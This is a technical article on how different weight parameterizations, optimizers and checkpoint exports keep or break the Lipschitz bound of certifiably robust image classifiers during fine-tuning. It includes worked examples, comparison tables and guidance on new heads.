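In exact arithmetic, every parameter value at which the map is defined gives a 1-Lipschitz layer. If every part of the network between the input and the scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The training images, labels, loss and learning rate only influence which $\theta$ the optimizer reaches, so they cannot break the bound. Fine-tuning on random labels would make the network useless, but its certificates would still be valid.

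In *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, Wang and Manchester (2023) call a parameterization "direct" if it is differentiable and accepts every vector of real numbers. Some popular maps don't quite meet this definition because they divide by a quantity that can be zero. Others are mathematically exact, but the software cuts a series short or relies on an estimate. The next section covers penalties and constrained optimizers, which control the weights in other ways.

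### The Cayley transform

The Cayley transform is a good first example because its proof is short and it has no exceptions. It starts from any square matrix $B$ of free numbers and forms $A = B - B^\top$. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that $A^\top = -A$. The effective weight is

$$Q = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}.$$

Trockman and Kolter (2021) note in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* that $I + A$ is always invertible. Suppose $(I + A)v = 0$ for some vector $v$. Multiplying by $v^\top$ gives $\|v\|^2 + v^\top A v = 0$. Because $A$ is skew-symmetric, the transpose of $v^\top A v$ is $-v^\top A v$. A scalar equals its own transpose, so $v^\top A v = 0$. Then $\|v\|^2 = 0$, so $v = 0$ and $I + A$ is invertible.

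For orthogonality, note that transposing $I - A$ gives $I + A$ and vice versa. Therefore

$$Q^\top Q = (I - A)^{-1}(I + A)(I - A)(I + A)^{-1} = I,$$

because the two middle factors commute, and after swapping them everything cancels. So $Q$ preserves the length of every vector.

In two dimensions, $A$ has only one free number $a$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & a \\ -a & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{1 + a^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 - a^2 & -2a \\ 2a & 1 - a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

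With $a = 0.5$, the diagonal entries are 0.6 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.8 in size, which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. If a large optimizer step moves $a$ to 0.9, the entries become 0.105 and 0.994 in size, a rotation by about 84 degrees. The layer now rotates its input much further but still doesn't stretch it. If the optimizer had instead added 0.4 to the size of the off-diagonal entries of the first rotation, they would have become 1.2, and the layer would stretch every vector by a factor of $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 1.2^2}$, or about 1.34.

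A layer often has different numbers of inputs and outputs. Trockman and Kolter handle this by padding the matrix with zeros and dropping the surplus columns or rows after the transform. A layer with more outputs than inputs still preserves lengths. One with fewer outputs discards some directions, so it can only preserve or shrink lengths.

### Other maps to orthogonal matrices

The matrix exponential also turns a skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one:

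$$\exp(A) = I + A + \frac{A^2}{2!} + \frac{A^3}{3!} + \cdots$$

For a skew-symmetric $A$, the transpose of $\exp(A)$ is $\exp(-A)$, which is also its inverse. However, software can compute only finitely many terms of the exponential series. Skew Orthogonal Convolution (SOC) is a convolutional layer based on this map. It scales $A$ to a spectral norm of 1 and uses five terms in training and twelve at inference, according to Prach, Brau and colleagues in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*.

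Stopping the series early can make the layer either shrink or stretch vectors. For a matrix $A$ of norm 1, five terms shrink the most affected vectors to 0.994 times their length, while six terms stretch them to 1.001 times their length. As long as the scaling keeps the norm of $A$ at or below 1, the error with twelve terms is at most about two parts in a billion, so truncation hardly matters.

The scaling also limits rotation, because the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix with norm 1 can't turn any vector by more than one radian, about 57 degrees. In *LOT*, Xu, Li and Li (2022) object to this kind of dependence on the norm. Without the scaling, a small $A$ gives a matrix close to the identity, so weight decay, which shrinks the free parameters during training, also pulls the layer towards leaving its input unchanged.

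Xu and colleagues use a map for which the size of the free matrix $V$ makes no difference:

$$W = (VV^\top)^{-1/2}\,V$$

This is the polar factor of $V$. It keeps the singular vectors of $V$ and sets every singular value to 1. $W$ is orthogonal because $WW^\top = (VV^\top)^{-1/2}\,VV^\top\,(VV^\top)^{-1/2} = I$. The formula fails only if $V$ has a singular value of zero.

An older method, Björck iteration, reaches the same matrix by repeated multiplication:

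$$W_{t+1} = W_t\left(I + \tfrac{1}{2}(I - W_t^\top W_t)\right)$$

Each step changes a singular value $s$ into $s(3 - s^2)/2$. Starting from 0.5, the values are 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Stopping early is safe here because

$$1 - \frac{s(3 - s^2)}{2} = \frac{(1 - s)^2(s + 2)}{2} \ge 0.$$

If every singular value starts between 0 and 2, none exceeds 1 in size after the first step of the iteration, so the software needs only a rough estimate of the spectral norm to scale the starting matrix. Stopping the iteration early, any time after that step, gives a layer that is not quite orthogonal but is still 1-Lipschitz. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, reports that 12 to 25 steps are needed in practice.

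Xu and colleagues compute the inverse square root with Newton's method. In exact arithmetic, this method changes the singular values by the same rule as Björck iteration, so stopping early should again be safe. But each step multiplies a small singular value by at most 1.5, so a value of 0.001 is still below 0.06 after ten steps.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, found that the method can fail to produce an orthogonal layer from a common random initialization, even with 50 steps. They measured the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is 1 for an orthogonal layer. A larger number proves that the layer isn't orthogonal, but it doesn't show whether the layer stretches anything by a factor of more than 1, which would invalidate a certificate. Rounding could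 still cause such stretching, and Xu and colleagues saw instability in 32-bit arithmetic. They switch to 64-bit to compute the final weights.

Lai and colleagues avoid iteration altogether with a block reflector, or BRO layer. Here $V$ is a tall matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns:

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

The matrix $P = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$ projects any vector onto the space spanned by the columns of $V$. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so $W = I - 2P$ satisfies $W^2 = I - 4P + 4P = I$. Since $W$ is also symmetric, it is orthogonal. The layer flips the $n$ directions in that space and leaves the $m - n$ directions orthogonal to it unchanged. If $V$ were square and invertible, the layer would be $-I$ whatever its parameters, so $n$ has to be smaller than $m$.

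### Rescaling without orthogonality

Spectral normalization makes a layer 1-Lipschitz without requiring it to be orthogonal. It divides a free matrix by its largest singular value, $W = V/\|V\|$. The formula is exact, but software usually estimates the norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $V^\top V$ and measures how much it grows. Brau and colleagues warn that this estimate approaches the true norm from below. If it is 1% too low, the layer's true constant is about 1.01. They recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, so any error makes the certificate too small instead of too large.

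Spectral normalization also preserves the ratios between singular values. If one is much larger than the rest, dividing by it makes the others tiny, and most of the signal disappears.

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, found a rescaling that needs no estimate. Their almost-orthogonal layer, or AOL, multiplies each column of a free matrix $V$ by its own factor. With $G = V^\top V$, the effective weight is

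$$W = VD, \qquad D_{ii} = \Big(\sum_j |G_{ij}|\Big)^{-1/2}$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix. To prove the bound, we need $x^\top G x \le x^\top D^{-2} x$ for every vector $x$. The difference between the two sides is

$$x^\top(D^{-2} - G)\,x = \sum_{i<j} |G_{ij}|\,(x_i - s_{ij}x_j)^2 \ge 0,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the sign of $G_{ij}$. A sum of squares can't be negative, so the spectral norm of $W$ is at most 1. If the columns of $V$ are already perpendicular, the rescaling just gives each one length 1, and the layer is orthogonal when $V$ is square. Otherwise it shrinks some directions.

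### Residual and sandwich layers

Deep networks often use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. An ordinary residual block $x + f(x)$ can have a Lipschitz constant of 2 even if $f$ is 1-Lipschitz. The simplest remedy is a weighted average, $\alpha x + (1 - \alpha)f(x)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

The convex potential layer, or CPL, builds the residual connection and the activation into one formula:

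$$x \mapsto x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^\top\sigma(Wx + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is usually ReLU. For any two inputs, each coordinate of ReLU's output changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in its input. The layer's outputs therefore differ by $(I - 2M)$ times the difference between its inputs, where $M = W^\top S W/\|W\|^2$ and $S$ is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of $M$ lie between 0 and 1, so those of $I - 2M$ lie between −1 and 1. But this layer is more sensitive than spectral normalization to errors in estimating $\|W\|$, and an estimate that is 1% too low can raise the layer's Lipschitz constant to about 1.04.

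The SLL layer, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), removes this weakness by replacing the estimated norm with a rescaling like that of Prach and Lampert.

Wang and Manchester's sandwich layer puts the activation between two matrices:

$$x \mapsto \sqrt{2}\,A^\top\Psi\,\sigma\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Psi^{-1}Bx + b\big)$$

A rectangular version of the Cayley transform produces $A$ and $B$ such that $AA^\top + BB^\top = I$, and $\Psi$ is diagonal with positive entries. Without the activation, the layer reduces to the matrix $2A^\top B$. Along each shared direction, $A$ has a singular value $\cos t$ and $B$ has $\sin t$, so $2A^\top B$ has $2\sin t\cos t = \sin 2t$, which is at most 1. Wang and Manchester prove that this form produces exactly the matrices with a spectral norm of at most 1.

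### What each map leaves out of reach

Fine-tuning can only find effective weights that the map can produce. The table lists the main gaps for square matrices.

| Map | Computation | Cannot produce | Undefined when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | Exact | Orthogonal matrices with determinant −1 or an eigenvalue of −1 | Never |
| Exponential, scaled | Truncated series | Determinant −1, or turns of more than 57 degrees | $A$ is zero |
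| Polar factor | Iteration | Non-orthogonal matrices | $V$ has a zero singular value |
| Block reflector | Exact | Anything except a reflection that flips $n$ directions | The columns of $V$ are dependent |
| Almost-orthogonal | Exact | Many shrinking matrices, such as half the identity | A column of $V$ is zero |
| Spectral normalization | Estimated norm | Matrices with a norm below 1 | $V$ is zero |
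| Sandwich, linear case | Exact | Nothing within the bound | Never |

An orthogonal matrix has determinant +1 or −1, and an optimizer can't move it from one to the other through gradual changes. A Cayley layer therefore stays at +1 however long someone fine-tunes it. The polar factor of $V$ can have either determinant, but to switch between them, $V$ has to cross a point where the map is undefined. A large enough step may jump over that point, although the gradient doesn't favor such a jump.

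In practice these gaps seem to do little harm. Trockman and Kolter tried multiplying their layers by random diagonal matrices of +1 and −1 to make the missing determinant available, and saw no improvement. The block reflector is the most restricted of the orthogonal maps, yet when Lai and colleagues varied $n$ from an eighth to three quarters of $m$, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 changed by only about half a percentage point. These networks were trained from scratch, however, so all their layers could adapt to one another. A fine-tuned network starts from matrices that suited another task, so it may be less able to compensate for a restriction.

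A square orthogonal layer also can't suppress any of its inputs, including pretrained features that are irrelevant to the new task. It can only rotate or reflect them, so a later layer with fewer outputs has to discard them. An almost-orthogonal or sandwich layer can shrink them directly.

One can also change maps before fine-tuning. If $W$ is orthogonal, then $(WW^\top)^{-1/2}W$ equals $W$, so a dense Cayley layer can become a polar-factor layer by setting $V = W$. The almost-orthogonal map also leaves an orthogonal matrix unchanged. Switching maps in this way preserves the network's function but changes which matrices the optimizer can reach.

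### Convolutions

Image networks consist mostly of convolutions, which slide a small kernel of weights across the image. A convolution is linear, so it is equivalent to multiplying its input by a huge matrix, but making the kernel orthogonal does not make that matrix orthogonal. The 3 × 3 kernel of ones in the previous section showed the same problem.

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, one for each frequency. If the kernel wraps around the edges of the image, the convolution acts on each frequency separately. With $c$ channels, each frequency has a vector of $c$ complex numbers, which the convolution multiplies by a $c \times c$ matrix. Because the transform preserves lengths when suitably scaled, the convolution's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. The kernel of ones has one channel, and its matrix at frequency zero is the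 single number 9, so it multiplies an image of constant brightness by 9.

Trockman and Kolter therefore pad the kernel to the size of the image, take its Fourier transform, and apply the Cayley transform to the matrix at each frequency. They multiply the Fourier transform of the image by the resulting matrices, then invert the Fourier transform. Each step preserves lengths, so the layer does too. With one channel, the Cayley transform turns the number at each frequency into a complex number of magnitude 1, so the layer can shift a wave pattern but can't strengthen or weaken it. The polar factor and the block reflector work the same way.

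The wrapping lets pixels on the left edge influence those on the right. Xu and colleagues reduce this by adding a border of zeros before the transform and cutting it off afterwards. Adding zeros doesn't change an image's length and cutting pixels can't increase it, so the bound still holds. Stride is harder to handle because a convolution with a stride of 2 skips every other position and so lacks the inverse that the Cayley transform requires. The usual workaround first rearranges each 2 × 2 block of pixels into four channels, which loses no information.

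The main drawback of the Fourier approach is its memory use. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 frequencies, and the Cayley layer stores intermediate results for all of them during training. Prach and colleagues estimate that these results contain about 170 times as many numbers as an ordinary 3 × 3 kernel, and the factor grows with the area of the image.

Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization (BCOP) avoids this by building a small kernel of width $k$ from $2k - 1$ matrices that Björck iteration has made orthogonal. The result runs as an ordinary convolution, but BCOP can't produce every orthogonal convolution, even among those with small kernels. SOC instead applies the exponential series directly to the image, with one convolution for each power of $A$. The almost-orthogonal rescaling also works on kernels.

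### Why these networks avoid ReLU

ReLU keeps the certificate valid, but its gradient is zero wherever it sets a value to zero. An ordinary network can compensate with larger weights, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot restore a signal that has shrunk.

A ReLU network that satisfies the bound can lose slope, as this attempt to compute $|x|$ shows. The first layer maps $x$ to the pair $(x, -x)/\sqrt{2}$, which has the same length as $x$. ReLU keeps the positive entry and sets the other to zero. The final layer adds the two entries and divides by $\sqrt{2}$, which gives $|x|/2$. This function has the right shape but half the slope, which also halves the network's margin.

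The MaxMin activation sorts its inputs in pairs, replacing $(a, b)$ with $(\max(a,b), \min(a,b))$. In the same example, it gives $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt{2}$, and a final layer that subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by $\sqrt{2}$ gives exactly $|x|$. Sorting only changes the order of the numbers, so both the signal and its gradient keep their length. MaxMin is the smallest case of GroupSort, which can also sort larger groups.

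Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual 1-Lipschitz networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Even so, Prach and colleagues got better results from CPL and SLL, which already contain a ReLU, when they added MaxMin between the layers.

These details matter because 1-Lipschitz networks have trouble fitting even their training data. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), which proposes an alternative to MaxMin, describes this as generally harder than generalizing to new data.

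A coding error in an activation can also break the bound. Boissin and colleagues tested a published activation called HouseHolder and found that its code lacked a factor of $1/\sqrt{2}$, which gave the activation a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt{2}$. A network with ten such activations would have a provable bound of 32 instead of 1.

### Speed, memory and accuracy

Prach and colleagues compared seven of these layers in the same architecture, tuning each one separately and giving every network the same training time on the same type of processor. The table shows each layer's certified robust accuracy at 36/255 after 24 hours of training, using the best of four network sizes.

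| Layer | Map | Extra work in use | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | Column rescaling | None | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% |
| BCOP | Björck iteration | None | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% |
| Cayley | Cayley transform | Fourier transforms | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% |
| LOT | Polar factor | Fourier transforms | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% |
| SOC | Exponential | Several convolutions | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
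| CPL | Residual | A second convolution | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| SLL | Residual | A second convolution | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% |

SOC came first on two of the three datasets, but it is slow at inference because it applies its convolutions repeatedly for every image. The largest version of LOT did not fit on a processor with 80 GB of memory. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL as the best overall compromise, and AOL or BCOP when inference speed matters most. On larger photographs, CPL did best, followed by BCOP and AOL, all of which use ordinary kernels. The Cayley layer did worse on these photographs.

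Orthogonality itself seems to matter less than one might expect. CPL outperforms several orthogonal layers even though it can shrink its input. Prach and colleagues found no sign of vanishing gradients in such layers, and they suggest that a skip connection or an initialization close to the identity helps more than orthogonality.

The ranking also depends on the rest of the setup. Lai and colleagues compared layers in a larger architecture and added millions of generated images to the training data. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 was 78.3% for their own block reflector, 78.2% for SOC, 77.7% for the Cayley layer, 76.8% for SLL and 76.4% for LOT. These results span less than two points, and the Cayley layer, one of the weakest in the earlier comparison, is close to the top. Because of the Cayley layer's memory needs, its network had only six convolutional layers, compared with twelve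 in the block reflector network.

The layers in that study differ far more in speed than in accuracy. In a smaller network on CIFAR-100, LOT took nearly five times as long to train as the block reflector. SOC trained slightly faster than the block reflector but took almost eight times as long at inference.

Newer software has reduced some of this overhead. The default convolution in Orthogonium extends BCOP to handle stride and other common options directly. On ImageNet, Boissin and colleagues measured its running time at no more than 1.13 times that of an ordinary convolution. They also rewrote SOC so that it computes its exponential kernel once per update instead of repeating the series for every image, which saves memory in particular.

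During fine-tuning, the compute needed for the map depends on how many layers the practitioner updates, because the effective weight of each updated layer has to be recomputed at every step. The practitioner can compute a frozen layer's effective weight once and store it, so a frozen AOL or BCOP backbone takes no more compute to run than an ordinary network. The matrices of layers that work in the frequency domain can also be stored, but only for one image size, so a new task with larger images needs a new set.

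## Updating the weights without leaving the bound

Brau and colleagues sort methods for keeping layers 1-Lipschitz during training by whether they put the constraint in the loss as a penalty, in the network as a map, or in the optimizer's update rule. The difference matters for fine-tuning because a person who downloads a trained network usually keeps its layers but supplies a new loss and a standard optimizer such as Adam. A map is part of the layers, so it continues to enforce the constraint. A penalty or special update rule is part of the original training script, so if the new script omits it, nothing keeps the layers within the bound.

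### Penalties

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, kept weight matrices close to orthogonal with the penalty

$$R_\beta(W) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero only when $W^\top W = I$. Minimizing it completely after every training step would take too long, so they take a single step towards its minimum after each ordinary update:

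$$W \leftarrow (1 + \beta)\,W - \beta\,WW^\top W$$

This changes each singular value $s$ to $s + \beta s(1 - s^2)$, so values above 1 shrink and values below 1 grow. With $\beta = 1/2$, it is the Björck iteration from the previous section and moves a singular value of 1.05 to 0.996 in one step. But Cisse and colleagues chose $\beta$ by validation performance and used 0.0003 on the CIFAR datasets. With that value, a singular value of 1.05 falls by only about 0.00003 per step and takes about 1,100 steps to lose half its excess over 1. If the classification loss pushes it up by the same amount each step, it stays at 1.05.

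In their trained networks, the singular values clustered tightly around 1. That was enough for their goal of improving measured robustness against a one-step attack. But a certificate needs an upper bound for every layer, and a singular value close to 1 can be above 1.

Fine-tuning a Parseval network without the correction is ordinary training that starts near the orthogonal matrices. Even with the correction, the fine-tuner has to compute the spectral norms afterwards, because the new loss may push the weights away from orthogonality harder than the old one did. The correction applies only to hidden layers, so only weight decay limits the head's weights. Residual layers mix their inputs with trainable weights that must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the original training code restores this condition after every step. A standard optimizer without that step could move the weights from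 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6, which would raise the layer's bound to 1.2.

### Maps

If the map stays in the network, the optimizer can't produce a weight matrix that breaks the bound. This holds for gradient descent, Adam, momentum and weight decay. Lezcano's *Parametrizations Tutorial* explains how this works in PyTorch. Once a programmer registers a map on a layer, PyTorch stores the free parameters under a separate name and recomputes the effective weight each time the layer uses it.

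This holds exactly only if the software computes the map exactly. In their tests of Orthogonium, Boissin and colleagues allow singular values to differ from 1 by at most 0.0001 to 0.005, depending on the method. The error depends on the number of iterations and can depend on the learning rate and weight decay, so they recommend checking it at the end of each training run. Fine-tuning with new settings therefore requires another check.

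Spectral normalization needs more care because it relies on an estimate of the norm. PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.spectral_norm* updates this estimate with one step of the power method whenever the layer uses its weight. In the example in its documentation, the normalized matrix has a spectral norm of 1.0081 instead of 1.

The update also happens only in training mode. Practitioners often switch a pretrained backbone to evaluation mode during fine-tuning, for example to hold batch-normalization statistics fixed. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.parametrizations* shows that the layer then estimates the norm as $u^\top V v$, where $u$ and $v$ are stored vectors that no longer change. Suppose $V$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.5, and $u$ and $v$ both point along the first axis, so the estimate is correctly 1. If fine-tuning raises the second entry to 2, the estimate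 is still 1, and the layer doubles inputs along the second axis.

Neither of PyTorch's built-in maps gives a valid bound for ordinary convolutions. The spectral version flattens the kernel into a matrix, which can underestimate the norm, as it did for the 3 × 3 kernel of ones. The orthogonal version, *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.orthogonal*, treats the kernel as a stack of small matrices and makes each one orthogonal. The 3 × 3 identity matrix is orthogonal, but as a convolution kernel it adds three pixels, so it triples the brightness of a uniform image.

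Some values change during fine-tuning without the optimizer updating them. Batch normalization, for example, updates its running statistics whenever it processes data in training mode, which changes how much it rescales its input. Orthogonium offers a replacement that subtracts a running mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. At inference, the subtraction only shifts the output, so new statistics can't affect the bound.

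### LipNeXt's optimizer

LipNeXt, the large network by Hu and colleagues, trains its orthogonal matrices directly instead of computing them through a map. Each matrix starts orthogonal, and the optimizer moves it only to other orthogonal matrices, apart from small numerical errors. The method adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update.

A small example shows why standard optimizers don't do this. Take a layer with $W = I$ and suppose that the gradient of the loss is

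$$G = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & -1 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, ordinary gradient descent gives $W - 0.01\,G$, which has a spectral norm of 1.023. The first step of Adam moves every entry by 0.01 in the direction opposite to its gradient:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.01 \\ -0.01 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}$$

The spectral norm of this matrix is 1.010, so a single Adam step has broken the bound. The violation can be much larger in wide layers. In a layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs, a first Adam step at a learning rate of 0.001 changes about four million entries by 0.001 each. If all these changes reinforced one another, they would add about 2 to the spectral norm. The bound has to hold for every step, even though a real step would rarely come close to this worst case.

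LipNeXt first removes the part of the gradient that would stretch the layer. The matrix $W^\top G$ is the sum of a symmetric part, which changes lengths, and a skew-symmetric part $A$, which rotates. The projected gradient keeps only the rotation:

$$\mathrm{grad} = G - W\,\frac{W^\top G + G^\top W}{2} = WA, \qquad A = \frac{W^\top G - G^\top W}{2}$$

In the example, $A$ has zeros on the diagonal and entries of −2 and 2 off it.

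Simply subtracting a multiple of the projected gradient would still leave the orthogonal set, because a straight step along a circle's tangent ends slightly outside the circle. If each step moves the matrix by 0.01 in this way, it also stretches it by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 0.01^2}$. This looks harmless, but after 1,000 steps the spectral norm is 1.05. LipNeXt therefore multiplies by a matrix exponential:

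$$W \leftarrow W\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\eta}{2}A\Big)$$

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is its product with $W$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01, the example layer rotates by 0.01 radians, and its spectral norm remains 1.

The full exponential takes a lot of computation, but these updates are usually small enough that a few terms of the series suffice. Let $\Delta$ be the matrix in the exponent. The optimizer truncates the series after the $\Delta^2$ term if the Frobenius norm of $\Delta$ is below 0.05, after $\Delta^3$ if it is below 0.25, and after $\Delta^4$ if it is below 1. For larger updates, it computes the full exponential.

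Stopping after $\Delta^2$ stretches the layer slightly, because a rotation by an angle $\theta$ then multiplies lengths by $\sqrt{1 + \theta^4/4}$. At the 0.05 limit, the stretch is at most two parts in ten million per step, or 0.02% over 1,000 steps. The two longer versions shrink lengths, so they can't break the bound in exact arithmetic.

To stop such errors from accumulating, the optimizer repairs each matrix at the end of every epoch. It computes the singular value decomposition $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ and replaces $W$ with $UV^\top$, which sets every singular value to 1 and gives the closest orthogonal matrix in the Frobenius norm. Without the repair, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%. The lower figure is correct only if the unrepaired network's spectral norms stayed at or below 1.

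The repair matters for short fine-tuning runs, which may stop mid-epoch. Multiplying $W$ by an orthogonal matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, so an update can't correct an error already in the weights. The safest approach is therefore to run the repair once before fine-tuning and again before saving.

Another component, Lookahead, periodically moves the weights halfway back towards an earlier position. Averaging the two matrices directly would preserve the bound, since the average of matrices with spectral norms of at most 1 also has a norm of at most 1, but the average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, averaging the identity with a rotation by 90 degrees shrinks every vector to 0.707 times its length. To keep the weights orthogonal, LipNeXt adds up the exponents of the recent steps, returns to the earlier matrix and applies the exponential of half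 the sum.

The published pseudocode for the optimizer's Adam version averages the projected gradient and exponentiates the result without first multiplying by $W^\top$. Implemented literally, it gives an exponent that is generally not skew-symmetric, so the update takes the weights out of the orthogonal set. One remedy is to keep Adam's running averages for the skew-symmetric matrix $A$ instead. Entries mirrored across the diagonal of $A$ have equal size and opposite sign, so Adam rescales them equally and the result stays skew-symmetric.

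The method works on square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt avoids kernels by shifting some channels to neighbouring positions between multiplications by orthogonal matrices. For other networks made of square matrices, Brau and colleagues describe the simpler option of taking an ordinary gradient step and then replacing the result with its polar factor, the same matrix $UV^\top$. This projection also works after an Adam step, but it adds a lot of computation to every update.

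### Exported checkpoints

Developers often store a finished network's effective weights as plain matrices and discard the maps. This leaves every prediction and certificate unchanged. But if someone then fine-tunes the stored matrices, the optimizer updates them without constraint and can move them outside the bound.

PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.parametrize.remove_parametrizations* exports a layer in this way by default. Lezcano demonstrates it on a skew-symmetric matrix, which remains trainable, and notes that the result has the right values "but it is unconstrained".

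DEEL, a research programme that maintains software for 1-Lipschitz networks, documents two similar functions. `condense` overwrites a layer's stored kernel with the constrained one but keeps the special layer type, whereas `vanilla_export` replaces the special layer with an ordinary one. In the PyTorch edition, DEEL's layer container logs a warning if it includes a layer of an unconstrained type. The exported model uses PyTorch's ordinary container, which gives no such warning.

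LipNeXt checkpoints carry the same risk without any export, because their weights are already plain matrices. In all these cases, fine-tuning produces no error message. The matrices have the expected shapes, the loss falls, and a certification script that assumes $L = 1$ still reports radii. Those radii may even grow, as in the earlier example of tripled scores, so a sudden rise in certified accuracy after fine-tuning is a reason to check the weights.

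The table extends the earlier example of 20 drifting layers to errors of other sizes. The margin is again 0.4, and the script outputs a radius of 0.283 in every case.

| Spectral norm of each layer | Example | Bound for 20 layers | Radius proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0001 | Strictest tolerance in Orthogonium's tests | 1.002 | 0.2823 |
| 1.005 | Loosest tolerance in Orthogonium's tests | 1.105 | 0.256 |
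| 1.0081 | PyTorch's spectral normalization example | 1.175 | 0.241 |
| 1.05 | Hypothetical drift after export | 2.65 | 0.107 |

In the last row, the proved radius falls below 36/255 (0.141). Reaching it again would require a prediction margin of 0.53, whereas 0.2 was enough before. With the original margin of 0.4, each layer could drift by at most 3.5% before the certificate at 36/255 failed. The original certificate at 72/255 (0.2824) held so narrowly that even the drift in the first row breaks it.

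An exported backbone keeps its Lipschitz bound as long as its weight matrices stay frozen, even if the biases change. BitFit preserves the bound because it fine-tunes only the biases.

To train the matrices themselves, the fine-tuner can first reapply an orthogonal map. If a square layer's current weight is orthogonal, PyTorch's orthogonal map stores it as a fixed matrix $B$ and computes the effective weight as $B\exp(A)$, starting from $A = 0$. The layer's function is unchanged at first, and any standard optimizer can then train $A$. Ordinary Adam could also train the square matrices of a LipNeXt network this way.

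If the layer's weight is no longer orthogonal, PyTorch replaces it with an orthogonal matrix from a QR decomposition. After unconstrained fine-tuning, this restores the layer's bound but changes the function the layer computes, so the network's accuracy and margins have to be measured again.

Restoring a map can also go wrong without breaking the bound. Lezcano's tutorial includes a Cayley layer that should reproduce a given 3 × 3 orthogonal matrix, but the printed distance between the two matrices is 1.067 instead of zero. The code for the inverse map has a reversed sign, so the layer produces the transpose of the intended matrix. The transpose is also orthogonal, so checking the spectral norm would not reveal the mistake, but comparing the network's outputs before and after the conversion would.

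Copying only the trainable parameters causes a similar problem. PyTorch saves $B$ with the layer but doesn't count it as trainable. Just after registration, $B$ holds the entire pretrained matrix, so a copy without it has a valid bound but loses all the training. With spectral normalization, the vectors $u$ and $v$ must also be copied. If they don't match the weights, the estimated norm may be far too low, in which case the bound fails.

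The table below lists what a checkpoint needs for fine-tuning under each method, and which optimizers preserve the bound.

| How the network enforces the bound | What must travel with the checkpoint | Safe optimizers |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The correction step, its strength $\beta$ and the rule for residual weights | None; measure every spectral norm afterwards |
| Exact map | The map's code, the free parameters and any fixed matrix such as $B$ | Any |
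| Iterative or estimated map | The same, plus the number of iterations and any stored vectors | Any, with a check of the norms afterwards |
| Update rule, as in LipNeXt | The orthogonal matrices, the optimizer's code and the repair step | The original optimizer, or any optimizer with a projection after every step |
| None, after export | The plain matrices, and a map to put back before training them | Any for biases; none for the matrices until the map is back |

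## Replacing the head and adding adapters

A new task usually has new classes, so whoever fine-tunes the network has to replace the old head. They may also insert adapters, small trainable parts that modify a frozen layer. The proof for the pretrained network doesn't cover these additions, so each new part needs its own bound.

### A new linear head

The simplest new head is an ordinary linear layer. With a backbone $g$, it gives class $i$ the score $f_i(x) = W_i \cdot g(x) + b_i$. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, show that if $g$ is 1-Lipschitz, the prediction $y$ has a certified radius of

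$$\min_{j \ne y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|W_y - W_j\|},$$

whatever the head's weights are. This is the pairwise bound of Tsuzuku and colleagues with a backbone constant of 1. The points where classes $y$ and $j$ tie form a flat boundary in the feature space, and the fraction is the exact distance from $g(x)$ to that boundary. Since the backbone never increases distances, the input has to move at least as far as the features do.

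Suppose the predicted class's logit exceeds a rival's by 3.0 and their weight rows differ by a vector of length 12. The certified radius against that rival is $3.0/12 = 0.25$. Code that still uses the formula for a 1-Lipschitz head divides by $\sqrt 2$ instead and reports 2.12, more than eight times the correct value.

The minimum has to cover every class, because the runner-up doesn't always give the smallest radius. If a third class trails the top class by 4.0 but their rows differ by a vector of length 20, the radius against it is only 0.2. A script that checked only the runner-up would report 0.25.

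Making the new head orthogonal would avoid all this, but Singla and colleagues argue that it hinders learning. The rows of an orthogonal head have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so turning one row towards its class forces the others to turn too. This matters most when there are many classes. When they left the head completely unconstrained in their experiments, its rows often grew long and the certificates shrank.

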